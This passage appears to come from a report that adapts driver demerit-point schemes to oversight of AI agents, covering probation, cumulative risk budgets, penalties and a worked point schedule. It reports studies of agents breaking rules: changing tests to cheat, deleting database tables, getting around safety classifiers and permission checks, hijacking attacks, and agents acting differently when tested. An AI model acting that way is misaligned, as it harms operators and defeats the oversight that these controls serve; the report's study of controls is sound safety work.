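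Risk can also rise when restrictions end. New drivers in Queensland pass through two provisional stages. The Monash University Accident Research Centre found unexpectedly high crash risk in the first year of the second stage and called for urgent investigation.

Northern Ireland may eventually provide better evidence. Jervis's *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK’s first graduated licence scheme launches* describes the scheme that started there on 1 October 2026. The Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026) lists a six-month learning period, a compulsory logbook and limits on passengers at night for new drivers under 24. The scheme applies to new learners of any age, so they cannot avoid it by waiting until 18.

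The government's *Graduated Driver Licensing (GDL) monitoring report 2024* (2026) contains collision figures from before the launch. But the reform also removes a 45 mph speed limit for learners and new drivers, so even a clear change in collisions will be hard to attribute to one measure.

### Courses that cancel points

Some authorities send drivers to a course before or after suspending their licences. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 24 randomised trials of education for licensed drivers. Twenty of the trials covered remedial education for problem drivers.

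| Outcome | Trials | Rate compared with no course | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offences | 19 | 4% lower | 2% to 6% lower |
| All crashes | 15 | 2% lower | 4% lower to 1% higher |
| Injury crashes | 4 | 12% higher | 12% lower to 41% higher |

The trials were of poor quality, and Ker and colleagues found signs that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished, so even the small fall in offences may not be real. Some outcomes had data from nearly 300,000 participants, which was enough to rule out even a modest benefit. All but one of the trials took place in the United States, and newer courses may be better, but those who offer them should have to show that they work.

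The review undermines the main argument for cancelling points, though it did not test whether cancelling them is a good idea. If a course barely changes how people drive, cancelling points mostly helps dangerous drivers keep their licences. If a course cancels two convictions, a driver needs eight instead of six to reach the limit. For a driver who averages two convictions a year, the chance of reaching it within two years falls from 21 to 5 per cent. Cancelling points also removes useful information, as with California's dismissed tickets.

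Singapore has reached a similar conclusion about its own course. The police introduced it for drivers who had used at least half of their points allowance, and cancelled three points for those who completed it (Singapore Police Force, 2015). They later raised this to four. In 2025 only 15 per cent of those offered a place accepted. A police review found only a marginal difference in reoffending between drivers who took the course and those who did not, although one might expect the volunteers to be keener to improve. The police will end the course in January 2027.

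Singapore is keeping a separate course of a day and a half for drivers facing a first suspension. Taking it will shorten the suspension from four months to six weeks. A driver with two convictions a year would commit about 0.4 more offences that lead to conviction in the extra eleven weeks on the road. If the course reduced offences by 4 per cent, it would take more than five years to prevent that many. Drivers suspended for a year or more must retake their driving tests, according to Tabla, a local newspaper.

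### Test miles for driverless cars

California puts driverless cars on a form of probation. The California DMV's 2026 rules require a manufacturer to test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

For a light vehicle, 50,000 miles is only about four years of one person's driving at 12,000 miles a year. The average Californian in Gebers's data had 0.2 accidents in four years, or one per 240,000 miles at that rate. A car that crashed three times as often would have a 54 per cent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash and a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing 500,000.

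The mileage requirement can therefore expose serious faults, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The DMV also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe. Manufacturers must report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, which are more common than crashes and so can reveal a problem sooner. In the first phase, safety driver takeovers also matter, because a good safety driver prevents crashes that would otherwise count against the car.

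### Starting a new agent on probation

A new AI agent has no record in its job, so a strict start is reasonable. The driving evidence supports staged permissions more than a lower points limit alone. An operator might first have a person approve every payment, then let the agent make small payments that are easy to reverse, and later raise the maximum payment. During the first stage, each payment the reviewer corrects should count as a violation, even though it did no harm.

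The stages should depend on the number of actions an agent has taken, not the number of days. If an agent makes 3,000 payments without a violation, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its violation rate is below one in 1,000. A month without violations is very weak evidence if the agent made only 20 payments. The Queensland result is a reason to keep checking closely after each new permission, because small payments may not prepare an agent for the problems of large ones. An agent that can tell when probation ends may become less careful afterwards, so some random checks should continue.

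An operator can add a lower risk-point limit during probation, but this will stop some reliable agents that were unlucky early on. An agent that reaches the limit should therefore return to the previous stage and take a test, which is a smaller loss to the operator than withdrawing the agent.

### When a record survives an update

A driver is still the same person after ten years, but an agent's model can change overnight. The agent's old record is then informative only if the new version behaves like the old one in the same job.

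Under the EU directive, drivers who add a new type of vehicle to their licence normally serve only what remains of their first probation. But someone with only a moped licence starts a new probation, and states may require extra probation where a vehicle calls for different skills. An operator could likewise decide for each new job whether an AI agent needs more probation.

| Change | Good record | Restrictions after violations |
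|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same agent | Carries over | Carry over |
| New instructions or tools | Carries over for tasks they do not affect | Stay until a test of the fault |
| New model version, same job | Supports a shorter probation | Stay until a test of the fault |
| New job | Does not count | Stay wherever the same fault could occur |

The table treats good and bad records differently because customers may lose money if the operator wrongly trusts a good record, whereas wrongly keeping a restriction only delays the agent until it passes a test. Keeping restrictions also prevents a developer from clearing them by giving the same model a new version number.

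A good record can shorten probation. Suppose an agent has averaged one violation per 10,000 payments, and the operator sees a 20 per cent chance that an update has raised this to one in 100. After 300 payments without a violation, that chance falls to about 1 per cent by Bayes' rule. With no earlier record, the operator would have to consider many more possible rates and need a longer trial. A smaller increase, say to one in 1,000, would also take far more than 300 payments to detect.

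Operators can do part of this before the new version touches real accounts, by giving both versions the same past tasks with the payment tool switched off and comparing their decisions. This works well for single decisions, such as approving an invoice, but less well for long tasks, because once the new version acts differently, the old log no longer shows how customers or other software would have responded.

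### Retraining an agent and testing it again

The poor results of retraining courses for drivers are weak evidence against retraining AI agents. A driver's course lasts a few hours, and the driver then goes back to the same habits, car and daily pressures. With an agent, a developer can change the model, and an operator can rewrite its instructions or remove a tool it misused. They can then test the agent a thousand times in the situation that led to the violation, which no examiner could do with a driver.

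A retrained agent may learn to handle the test cases without learning the general rule, so the test should include cases the developer did not use in training. Fixing one fault can also cause another, so the operator should repeat the tests for tasks the agent used to do well. If the results are worse, the operator can go back to the old version with its old restrictions.

An agent should regain its freedom by passing these tests, not by completing retraining. A British retest mainly shows whether someone can drive well beside an examiner, but many offences are ones drivers choose to commit when nobody is watching. An agent may also behave differently when tested, so the test should resemble its ordinary work as closely as possible.

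## Tests of cumulative risk budgets for AI agents

No published study appears to have tested a scheme for AI agents modelled on driving points, which would assign points to each violation, keep a running total and suspend the agent at a threshold. The closest match is *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), in which a simulated self-driving car faces 1 point for exceeding the speed limit by less than 10 mph, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph and 3 for anything faster. If the car has to break a rule, its planning program can choose the plan with the fewest points. Unlike a licensing authority, the program uses points to decide what the car does next rather than to judge what it has already done.

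However, researchers have tested budgets that charge agents for risky actions in advance. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) limits the losses a whole group of agents can cause. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk an agent can take within one task. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sets aside a reserve for each action, as an insurer would. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores actions one at a time and keeps no total.

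| Design | What it charges for | Who sets the price | How charges clear | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility budget | Loss likely to remain after refunds and other remedies | A pricing service outside the agent's control | Reset at the end of each budget period | The software blocks the action or asks a person |
| Tail-risk budget | Risk of each step, judged by its worst likely outcomes | Fixed rules and a second language model | Each task has its own budget | The agent tries other steps, then the task ends |
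| Insurance-style reserve | Extra loss compared with a safe alternative | A fixed contract and a loss estimate | No immediate refund, even if no loss occurs | The software substitutes the safe alternative or asks a person |
| AURA | Nothing, but each action gets a score from 0 to 100 | A language model, with human review | There is no total | High-scoring actions go to a person |

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

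Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in total per trading day. A price alert gives all the agents a good reason to buy at the same time. Each order is within its agent's limit, so a check on individual orders approves them all.

The irreversibility budget adds a shared balance. Before an agent can place an order, the software checks that

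spent + reserved + c ≤ B

- B is the budget, here 250,000 dollars.
- Spent is the total charged for completed actions.
- Reserved is the total set aside for approved actions that are still in progress, so that two agents cannot use the same remaining budget.
- c is the charge for the new action.

The full design makes this check for the agent, for the workflow it belongs to and for the company.

The charge is a deliberately high estimate of the loss left after any refund or cancellation. In the simulation, the company recovers 75 per cent of an order's value on average, but less than 48 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The software therefore charges 52 per cent of the value. A typical order of 15,000 dollars uses 7,800 dollars of the budget, about twice its average loss of 3,750 dollars.

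Agents cannot influence how much of the risk budget an action uses. The software identifies each action from the tool and the request, so an agent cannot reduce the amount by describing a non-refundable payment as refundable. If the software does not recognise an action, it deducts the highest amount that could apply.

Over a budget period of 1,000 time steps, the 50 agents together normally propose about 24 orders. The alert makes each agent 100 times as likely to buy during 50 of those steps, which adds about 125 orders. With checks on single orders only, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. The shared budget kept losses within the limit in every run, at an average of 0.48 times the limit.

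Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's most striking figure, an overdraw of 48 times the limit in a fleet of 1,000 agents, follows largely from the set-up. The fleet was 20 times as large as the earlier fleet of 50, which had an overdraw of 2.4 times the limit, but the limit was still 250,000 dollars. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept more risk than one with 50. The simulation does show that checks on single orders don't limit the total. They were enough for ten agents, but they can become inadequate as an operator adds agents, even if no rule changes.

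One alternative that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested, a "circuit breaker", works more like licence points because it reacts to harm that has already happened. It stops all the agents once recorded losses reach the limit. When losses were recorded immediately, they ended at 1.03 times the limit. When they were recorded 50 steps late, by which time the burst of buying could be over, they reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no shared control.

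### The cost in useful work

The budget allowed every routine order before the alert but only 14 per cent of the orders during it. Many of the blocked orders may have been good ones, since the alert was a sensible reason to buy. The burst of orders also used up the budget, so agents could not place ordinary orders until the next period. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra actions per period brought the share of orders completed after the burst back to 93 per cent, but added 75,000 dollars of approved risk.

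Separate budgets for each workflow also helped. When one workflow misbehaved under a single shared budget, a well-behaved one could complete only 48 per cent of its work. Capping the misbehaving workflow at 60 per cent of the total budget raised that share to 89 per cent.

The results depend heavily on correct prices, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests with wrong ones show.

| Change to the simulation | Result |
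|---|---|
| Charges half as high as they should be | Losses exceed the limit in 32% of runs |
| Charges four times as high as they should be | Only 5% of the proposed value goes through |
| Final payments priced as refundable | Losses exceed the limit in 77% of runs |
| Average recovery drops from 75% to 25% during the burst | Losses exceed the limit in 59% of runs |
| The same drop, with prices corrected after 5 steps | Losses exceed the limit in 39% of runs |

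An operator will soon notice if actions deduct too much from the risk budget, because work stops. Deductions that are too small may go unnoticed until losses occur, which is a good reason to start with large ones.

When some payments were refundable and others final, deducting different amounts from the risk budget for each type let agents do 1.8 times as much business as deducting every payment's full value. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the payments were more alike. Demerit point tariffs for drivers have compared much less favourably with a plain count of offences, but authorities have to guess how much risk each offence carries, while the simulation supplies the true risk of each payment.

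The simulated agents place orders at random, without using a language model, and do not react when the software refuses one. The simulation therefore tests the accounting but does not test how agents behave. It also omits refunds to the budget, so it probably overstates the loss of useful work. To check whether real agents act alike, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records from two public benchmarks and found that the task largely determined which outside actions agents took. This makes bursts like the simulated one plausible, though the records come from tests rather than from companies.

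### A budget for the worst outcomes of one task

An average can understate the risk of a rare disaster. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of incurring 100 points and otherwise incurs none, its average is 1 point. Pan and colleagues therefore have the software generate 200 possible outcomes of each step, score them, and average roughly the worst 5 per cent, with slightly more weight on the very worst. In this example, about two of the 200 outcomes would incur 100 points, and the average of the worst 11 would be about 18.

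The agent may take the step only if this figure fits within what remains of the task's 20-point budget. After the step, the software deducts the score for what actually happened. If the figure is too high, the agent tries something else, and after about three failures the software gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

Fixed rules first score each step by the tool, the recipient and any personal data involved. By these rules alone, reading an internal file scores 0.4 points and sending an email outside the company scores at least 38.9, nearly twice the whole budget. A second language model also scores the step in context, and the final score combines the two.

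Pan and colleagues tested the budget on benchmarks in which someone tries to hijack the agent. The table gives their results on AgentDojo, one of these benchmarks. GuardAgent is an earlier defence that checks each step separately.

| Defence | GPT-4o: hijackings | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-5.2: hijackings | GPT-5.2: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 56.7% | 6.8% | 76.9% |
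| GuardAgent | 5.0% | 34.9% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Tail-risk budget | 3.9% | 63.3% | 1.4% | 76.4% |

The budget was about as safe as GuardAgent and reduced useful work much less. It did less well on a harder benchmark, where the success rate of direct attacks on four models fell from 77 to 45 per cent.

It is unclear whether the running total is what reduced hijackings. When Pan and colleagues removed the shared budget, hijackings were at least as common as with no defence, which suggests that the software had stopped blocking anything. A better test would replace the budget with a separate limit for each step and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

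The published error rates also don't show how much harmless work the budget blocks. Pan and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 36.7 per cent of harmless cases, but that is exactly the share of tasks that GPT-4o failed to complete. The same table gives a rate of 43.3 per cent for an agent with no defence, which cannot have flagged anything.

The agent also needs 2.3 times as much computation, because it generates and scores so many outcomes. Random errors in a tenth of the risk scores barely affected safety but lowered task completion from 64 to 59 per cent. A consistent error, such as always underrating the risk of one dangerous tool, would probably do more damage, because averaging over many outcomes would not cancel it.

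### Setting a reserve aside for each action

Chen's software compares each proposed action with a safe alternative. The alternative to a large refund is a draft refund that a person has to approve, and the alternative to deleting a database table is a note that the agent proposed deleting it. The software counts the estimated extra loss from going ahead, plus a margin for error, against the agent's risk budget. Reading data, adding records and making small payments don't count against it.

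Total losses should have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever exceeding the total reserves, so Chen divides that 5 per cent equally among the actions. With 100 actions, each reserve must cover its action's loss with 99.95 per cent confidence. An operator relying only on past cases would need about 6,000 of them, none with a loss larger than the reserve, to support that figure.

The clearest comparison with a simpler control comes from a simulation of five customer-service cases. Turning away customers with a good claim counts as a loss, so a control cannot succeed by blocking everything.

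| Control | Share of risky activity allowed | Average loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | 287 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | 52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | 147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | 302 |

With a budget of 700, the software allowed slightly more activity than with the fixed cap, and losses were about half as large. This is encouraging, but five invented cases cannot show how large the advantage would be in a real business.

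Chen also replayed 360 recorded attempts at database work under different budgets. Up to a budget of 6,250, no agent deleted a table, and the average loss was at most 227 dollars. Raising the budget by 4 per cent, to 6,500, allowed the deletion, which went ahead in 53 per cent of the attempts. The average loss rose to 947 dollars, close to the 1,075 dollars with no control. The danger of counting a disastrous action as a finite amount of risk is that a small increase in the budget can allow it.

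The budget needed to allow half of the risky activity was 22 times as large for the database work as for the refunds, so an operator cannot use one limit for every job. Actions that require no reserve also cause problems. In an early version of the rules, one refund of 500 dollars required a reserve of 675, while ten credits of 50 dollars each required none. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer.

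### Scoring actions one at a time

In AURA, a language model rates an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. The score is the weighted average of these ratings, multiplied by 100. On the suggested scale, the agent may proceed on its own below 30, needs some safeguard from 30 to 60, and must ask a person above 60. In the one worked case, an agent is about to open an account on an unfamiliar website. The action scores 58, so the agent first asks the user to confirm the email address and verifies the user's identity.

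An agent under these rules could take a thousand actions that score 29 without anyone reviewing them. AURA stores past scores to rate similar actions faster, but it doesn't add them up. Averaging can also hide a serious problem. An action that rates 1 on one of ten equally weighted dimensions and 0.1 on the others scores only 19. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this and recommend also checking how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions. They list benefits such as fewer unintended registrations but report no experiment that measures them.

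AURA can, however, stop a single dangerous action when plenty of budget remains, which a cumulative total cannot do. An operator could use a score to decide whether an action needs approval and a budget to limit the total risk of approved actions.

### Whether old charges should fade

None of the three budgets uses gradual decay, so their tests do not show how well it works. The argument for decay is that if charges for permitted actions never cleared, every agent would eventually run out of budget, however careful it was. With decay, however, harm spread over a long time may never reach the limit.

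If the points on an agent's record keep a fraction q of their weight from one day to the next, and the agent collects p new points every day, the total levels off at

p / (1 − q)

Suppose points lose half their weight in a week, so that q is 0.906, and the limit is 100. If an agent collects 9 points a day, its total levels off at about 95, so it can keep collecting 3,285 points a year indefinitely. Without decay, it would reach the limit on the twelfth day. An operator who chooses this limit and rate of decay is in effect tolerating up to 9.4 points a day forever. That may be reasonable, but the operator should work out this figure and consider whether a year at that rate would be acceptable.

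Resets have the same weakness. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests, a campaign of transfers ran across three budget periods, and a budget that reset each period let 72 per cent of it through. A single limit for the whole time either stopped normal work or had no effect.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, argue that agents which work unattended through many tasks need a safety record that neither resets between tasks nor fades with time. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose automatic controls that can tighten an agent's limits or stop the agent, but never relax the limits, partly so that nobody can trick the system into becoming lenient. They have not yet tested this quantitatively. They also describe a feedback loop in which tight limits block more actions, the system counts the blocked actions as further signs of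 trouble, and the limits stay tight.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the operator keeps separate totals for permitted risk and for violations. The budget for permitted risk can then refill. A violation is evidence of a fault, so time alone is a poor reason to discount it. Drivers may become more careful as they get older, but a model that nobody has changed will still have the same fault next month. An old violation should count for less after a repair, or after a long series of similar actions without a repeat.

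### Whether language models respond to penalties

Deterrence, unlike blocking, depends on how the agent responds to the threat. The legal analysis *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that fines or imprisonment are unlikely to deter AI agents, because agents do not value money or freedom by default. No published experiment appears to have told a language model how many risk points it had left and what it would lose at the limit, but several experiments have tested related threats.

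In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. In some trials, the researchers added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The table shows how often the models obeyed the regulation.

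| Model | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five other models | 100% | 100% |

Mentioning the fine made seven models less obedient and left five unchanged, although the paper's summary describes a substantial fall in obedience in all of them. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study in which more parents collected their children late after a daycare centre began fining them for it. A fine can look like a price for permission, and this one was low, since it only equalled the saving and the company would probably not have to pay it.

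The instructions introduced the fine and the weak enforcement together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. A heavier threat did not work on every model. When the regulation was optional but a fine of 7,200 dollars was likely, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in only 18 per cent of trials, even though the expected fine was far greater than the saving. The company would have paid the fine in all these trials, so they show how models respond to a penalty on their operator, not on themselves.

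*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how often models cheated, for example by changing a test they had been told to leave alone. Warning models of a shutdown did not reduce cheating, a result the paper treats as exploratory. It suggests that models may take such an explicit threat as a sign that someone is testing them. A notice that a human auditor reviews every file change reduced cheating overall, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance and came mostly from GPT-5.6. DeepSeek and Qwen did not respond to the notice.

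Actual punishment was no more effective in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which simulated a town whose inhabitants were all agents based on a Grok model and could steal, fight and set fire to buildings. In one of its four studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, one agent, whose instructions prompted it towards crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this is close to a case study of one offender. Offenders also retaliated against the agents who had reported them.

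The other agents may have responded to better detection, but the evidence is weak. When victims could prove a crime from a shared record of every action, 92 per cent of reports succeeded, compared with 42 per cent when they had to rely on witnesses. Crime was lower with the shared record in four of five pairs of runs, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 19 per cent of the time.

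In 18 runs, the software blocked all 341 attempted crimes before the agents could commit them. In other runs it permitted a limited number of crimes, in effect a budget for violations, and the agents never exceeded the limit. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the system they tested, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

A model may keep trying after an action is refused. In a small live test, Chen gave three models two database tasks and a budget too small for the harmful action in each. After the first refusal, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further actions that would have counted against the budget, depending on the model and the task. The model that made the most such proposals on one task made the fewest on the other. These proposals may have included reasonable attempts to finish the task another way, but an operator should expect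 an agent at its limit to keep trying.

When the budget was large enough to allow deleting an important table, the two GPT models deleted it in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. The software would have allowed the deletion every time, so the difference came from the models. Chen did not vary what the models knew about the budget, so there is no evidence that the difference was a response to it.

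An agent trying to save its points would also have to predict how many the rest of its task would need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make this prediction for ordinary resources at each step, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly better at it, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness, but training improved the skill. Predicting risk points may be harder, because an agent can learn from experience how much computation a task uses, while the points for a risky action depend on a schedule it may never have seen.

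## A worked point schedule for an AI agent

This example shows how the parts of a points scheme fit together for an imaginary office agent that answers emails, updates records and pays small invoices. The operator gives it points only for confirmed violations and handles permitted risks separately. All figures in the table are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Setting | Assumed value |
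|---|---|
| Activity | 200 actions a day, every day |
| Violation rate | One confirmed violation per 6,000 actions |
| Tariff | 3 points per confirmed violation |
| Expiry | 30 days after the violation |
| Threshold | 12 points |
| Sanction | A person must approve every action |

Four recorded violations within 30 days bring the agent to the threshold. If reviewers miss half of all violations, an agent with this record breaks a rule once in 3,000 actions.

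### The chance of reaching 12 points

The expected number of violations in a 30-day window, λ, is

λ = 200 × 30 × 1/6,000 = 1

If violations are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k violations in the window:

P(k) = exp(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The chance of being at the threshold is one minus the chances of having zero, one, two or three violations:

P(4 or more) = 1 − exp(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 1 − 0.368 × 2.667 = 0.019

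The agent would therefore hold 12 points or more on about 1.9 per cent of days, ignoring earlier suspensions. The table shows the same calculation for lower totals, for an agent that breaks rules five times as often, and for one that is as careful as the original but does ten times as much work.

| Points on a given day | As assumed (λ = 1) | Five times the violation rate (λ = 5) | Ten times the activity (λ = 10) |
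|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 26% | 96% | 99.95% |
| 9 or more | 8% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 12 or more | 1.9% | 73% | 99% |

The threshold separates the careless agent from the ordinary one fairly well, but under it the busy agent ranks as the worst of the three. Measuring the window as 6,000 actions would return the busy agent's chance of reaching the threshold to 1.9 per cent.

Suspension is more common than the daily figure suggests. An agent with the assumed rate has about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 12 points in its first year. An operator with 20 such agents could expect to suspend about nine of them that year, although none had become less reliable. Raising the threshold to 15 points would cut the first-year chance to about 13 per cent, but it would also cut the careless agent's chance of being at the limit on a given day from 73 to 56 per cent.

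If one agent in 20 has a fault that multiplies its violation rate by five, about two-thirds of the agents at 12 points on a given day will be faulty. If only one in 100 has such a fault, the share falls to 28 per cent. The operator should investigate before concluding that a suspended agent needs retraining.

### How the assumed rate compares with published ones

No published count of confirmed violations per action in ordinary office work appears to exist. The nearest figures come from the AI company Anthropic, which monitors its own staff's use of its Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses from the model), the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks switched off.

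If each completion were one action, the office agent would have at most one violation per 10,000 actions and would be at 12 points on at most 0.3 per cent of days. But one completion can contain several actions or none, and the violation rate covers only some kinds of violation, and only those the monitoring caught.

For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives upper limits on the rates of four kinds of violation. The limits are 0.01 per cent each for getting around restrictions and for starting helper agents with too much freedom, and 0.0002 per cent each for clear dishonesty and for unauthorised data transfers. They add up to about one in 4,900 completions, close to the assumed rate. Most of these cases involved pre-release versions of the model.

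Tests built around difficult rules produce far higher violation rates. *NOMOS* (2026) counted 188 violations in 456 simulated customer-service tasks. At that rate, the office agent would reach 12 points after about ten tasks.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on cases where they could not see the facts that made an action a violation. The agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky cases, and in 122 when their instructions included the organisation's general rules. An agent that failed in 41 per cent of such cases would match the assumed rate only if it met one about every 12 days.

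One violation per 6,000 actions is therefore plausible for routine work but much too optimistic for work full of hidden restrictions. An operator has to measure the rate in the actual job, which takes time. After 300 days and ten violations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the office agent's true rate would still run from one in 12,500 actions to one in 3,300.

### When violations arrive together

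The Poisson calculation fails when violations share a cause. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked its work. An office agent that loses access to a shared folder could break several rules in one morning and none for the rest of the month.

Even correct actions can affect what an agent does next. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gave 13 small models queues of ten items to process. In one kind of queue, some files were under a legal hold, which forbids deleting them. The seventh item was restricted, and the third was either an ordinary item or a permitted one that looked like the seventh. After correctly acting on the look-alike, models could go on to act on the restricted item too, so the chance of a violation depended on the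 earlier items in the queue.

The same model can also take unwanted actions at very different rates in different settings. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5's rate below 0.01 per cent of monitored completions and calls it comparable to Claude Mythos 5's. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a run contains many completions and the test ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, but an average from everyday use would still have been a poor guide to that test.

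Bursts of violations can make suspension either more or less likely. In the next table, the office agent always averages one violation per 30 days, but its violations come in bursts of different sizes.

| Violations per burst | Average bursts in 30 days | Chance of being at 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

With bursts of four, a single burst is enough to reach the limit, so the chance is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22 per cent. Larger bursts are rarer, so the chance falls again. An agent that makes 100 mistakes at once spends fewer days at the limit than one whose mistakes are independent, although both make the same number in the long run. Its 300 points also come too late to prevent the damage, because reviewers must first confirm the 100 mistakes.

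The schedule therefore needs a rule that applies before violations are confirmed. For example, three suspected violations within an hour could pause the agent until someone has looked at them. The operator could then cap the points for violations with a single cause at 6, half the threshold, much as Luxembourg does for drivers. When violations come in bursts of four, the cap reduces the chance of being at 12 points from 22 to 2.6 per cent. The cap makes sense only alongside the automatic pause, since without the pause an agent could do unlimited harm from a single cause and receive only 6 points.

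### Expiry compared with decay

Under expiry, the office agent's balance is 3 points for each violation in the last 30 days. Under exponential decay, the sum runs over all past violations:

balance = sum of 3 × 2^(−age/h)

Here h is the half-life, the time in which a point loses half its weight. To compare the two methods fairly, the operator can choose h so that both give the same average balance. With expiry, each point counts in full for 30 days. With decay, the weights of a point over its whole life add up to h/ln 2 days. Setting the two equal gives

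h = 30 × ln 2 = 20.8 days

At the assumed rate, the balance then averages 3 points under either method, but decay is less strict. The decaying balance varies less around its average, so it is at 12 or more points only about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.9 per cent under expiry. To keep the same chance of suspension, an operator who switched to decay would have to lower the threshold to about 8.4 points.

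The difference is clearest after four unrelated violations on one day.

| Days since the violations | Balance with expiry | Balance with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 6.2 |
| 29 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 31 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.6 |

The table treats the four violations as simultaneous. If they happened two hours apart and the software updated the balance continuously, the points from the earlier ones would have decayed slightly by the fourth. The balance would peak at 11.95, just below the threshold, and the agent would not be restricted. With continuous decay, a threshold that is an exact multiple of the tariff in practice requires one more violation than it seems to. Setting the threshold at 11 points would avoid this for violations on the same day.

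### How long a suspension should last

If a suspension lasted only while the balance was at 12 or above, decay would end it almost at once. With expiry instead of decay, the suspension would last about nine days on average, but its length would depend on the spacing of the violations and not on how serious they were. Four violations on one day would suspend the agent for 30 days. If the first of the four was 29 days old when the fourth occurred, the suspension would end the next day.

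The suspension therefore needs a fixed length that doesn't depend on later changes in the balance. Suppose the operator sets it at 14 days from when the balance reaches the threshold. At the assumed rate, this would prevent about half a violation on average, or about 2.3 for an agent with five times that rate. Most of the benefit has to come from what the operator finds and fixes during the suspension.

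OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a suspension that depended on repairs and had no fixed length. OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model worked around security restrictions. It built new tests from these failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after these checks.

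A fixed minimum suspension is still useful because staff who want the agent back may press for a quick test. The office agent could therefore stay suspended for at least 14 days, and longer if it has not passed tests for the fault by then.

The operator also has to decide what balance the agent returns with. Under expiry, an agent suspended after four violations on one day would still have 12 points on day 14 and would be suspended again immediately. Resetting the balance to zero would allow the agent as many violations before its next suspension as an agent with a clean record. A balance of 6 points, lasting another 30 days, is a reasonable compromise because two more violations in that time would suspend the agent again. Decay gives a similar result without a special rule, since 12 points shrink to 7.5 in 14 days and two more violations would also push the balance above 12.

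The choice between expiry and decay matters less because the suspension length is set separately. The office agent's points still expire rather than decay, so that anyone can check its balance by counting recent violations.

### Warnings and direct stops

Warnings before the threshold let the operator act earlier. They have to take little effort to handle, because even an agent at the assumed rate has 6 or more points on about one day in four.

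| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 6 points | The operator receives a list of the recent violations |
| 9 points | Reviewers check more of the agent's actions and look for a common cause |
| 12 points | A person approves every action for at least 14 days, until the agent passes tests |
| Three suspected violations within an hour | The agent pauses until someone has looked at them |
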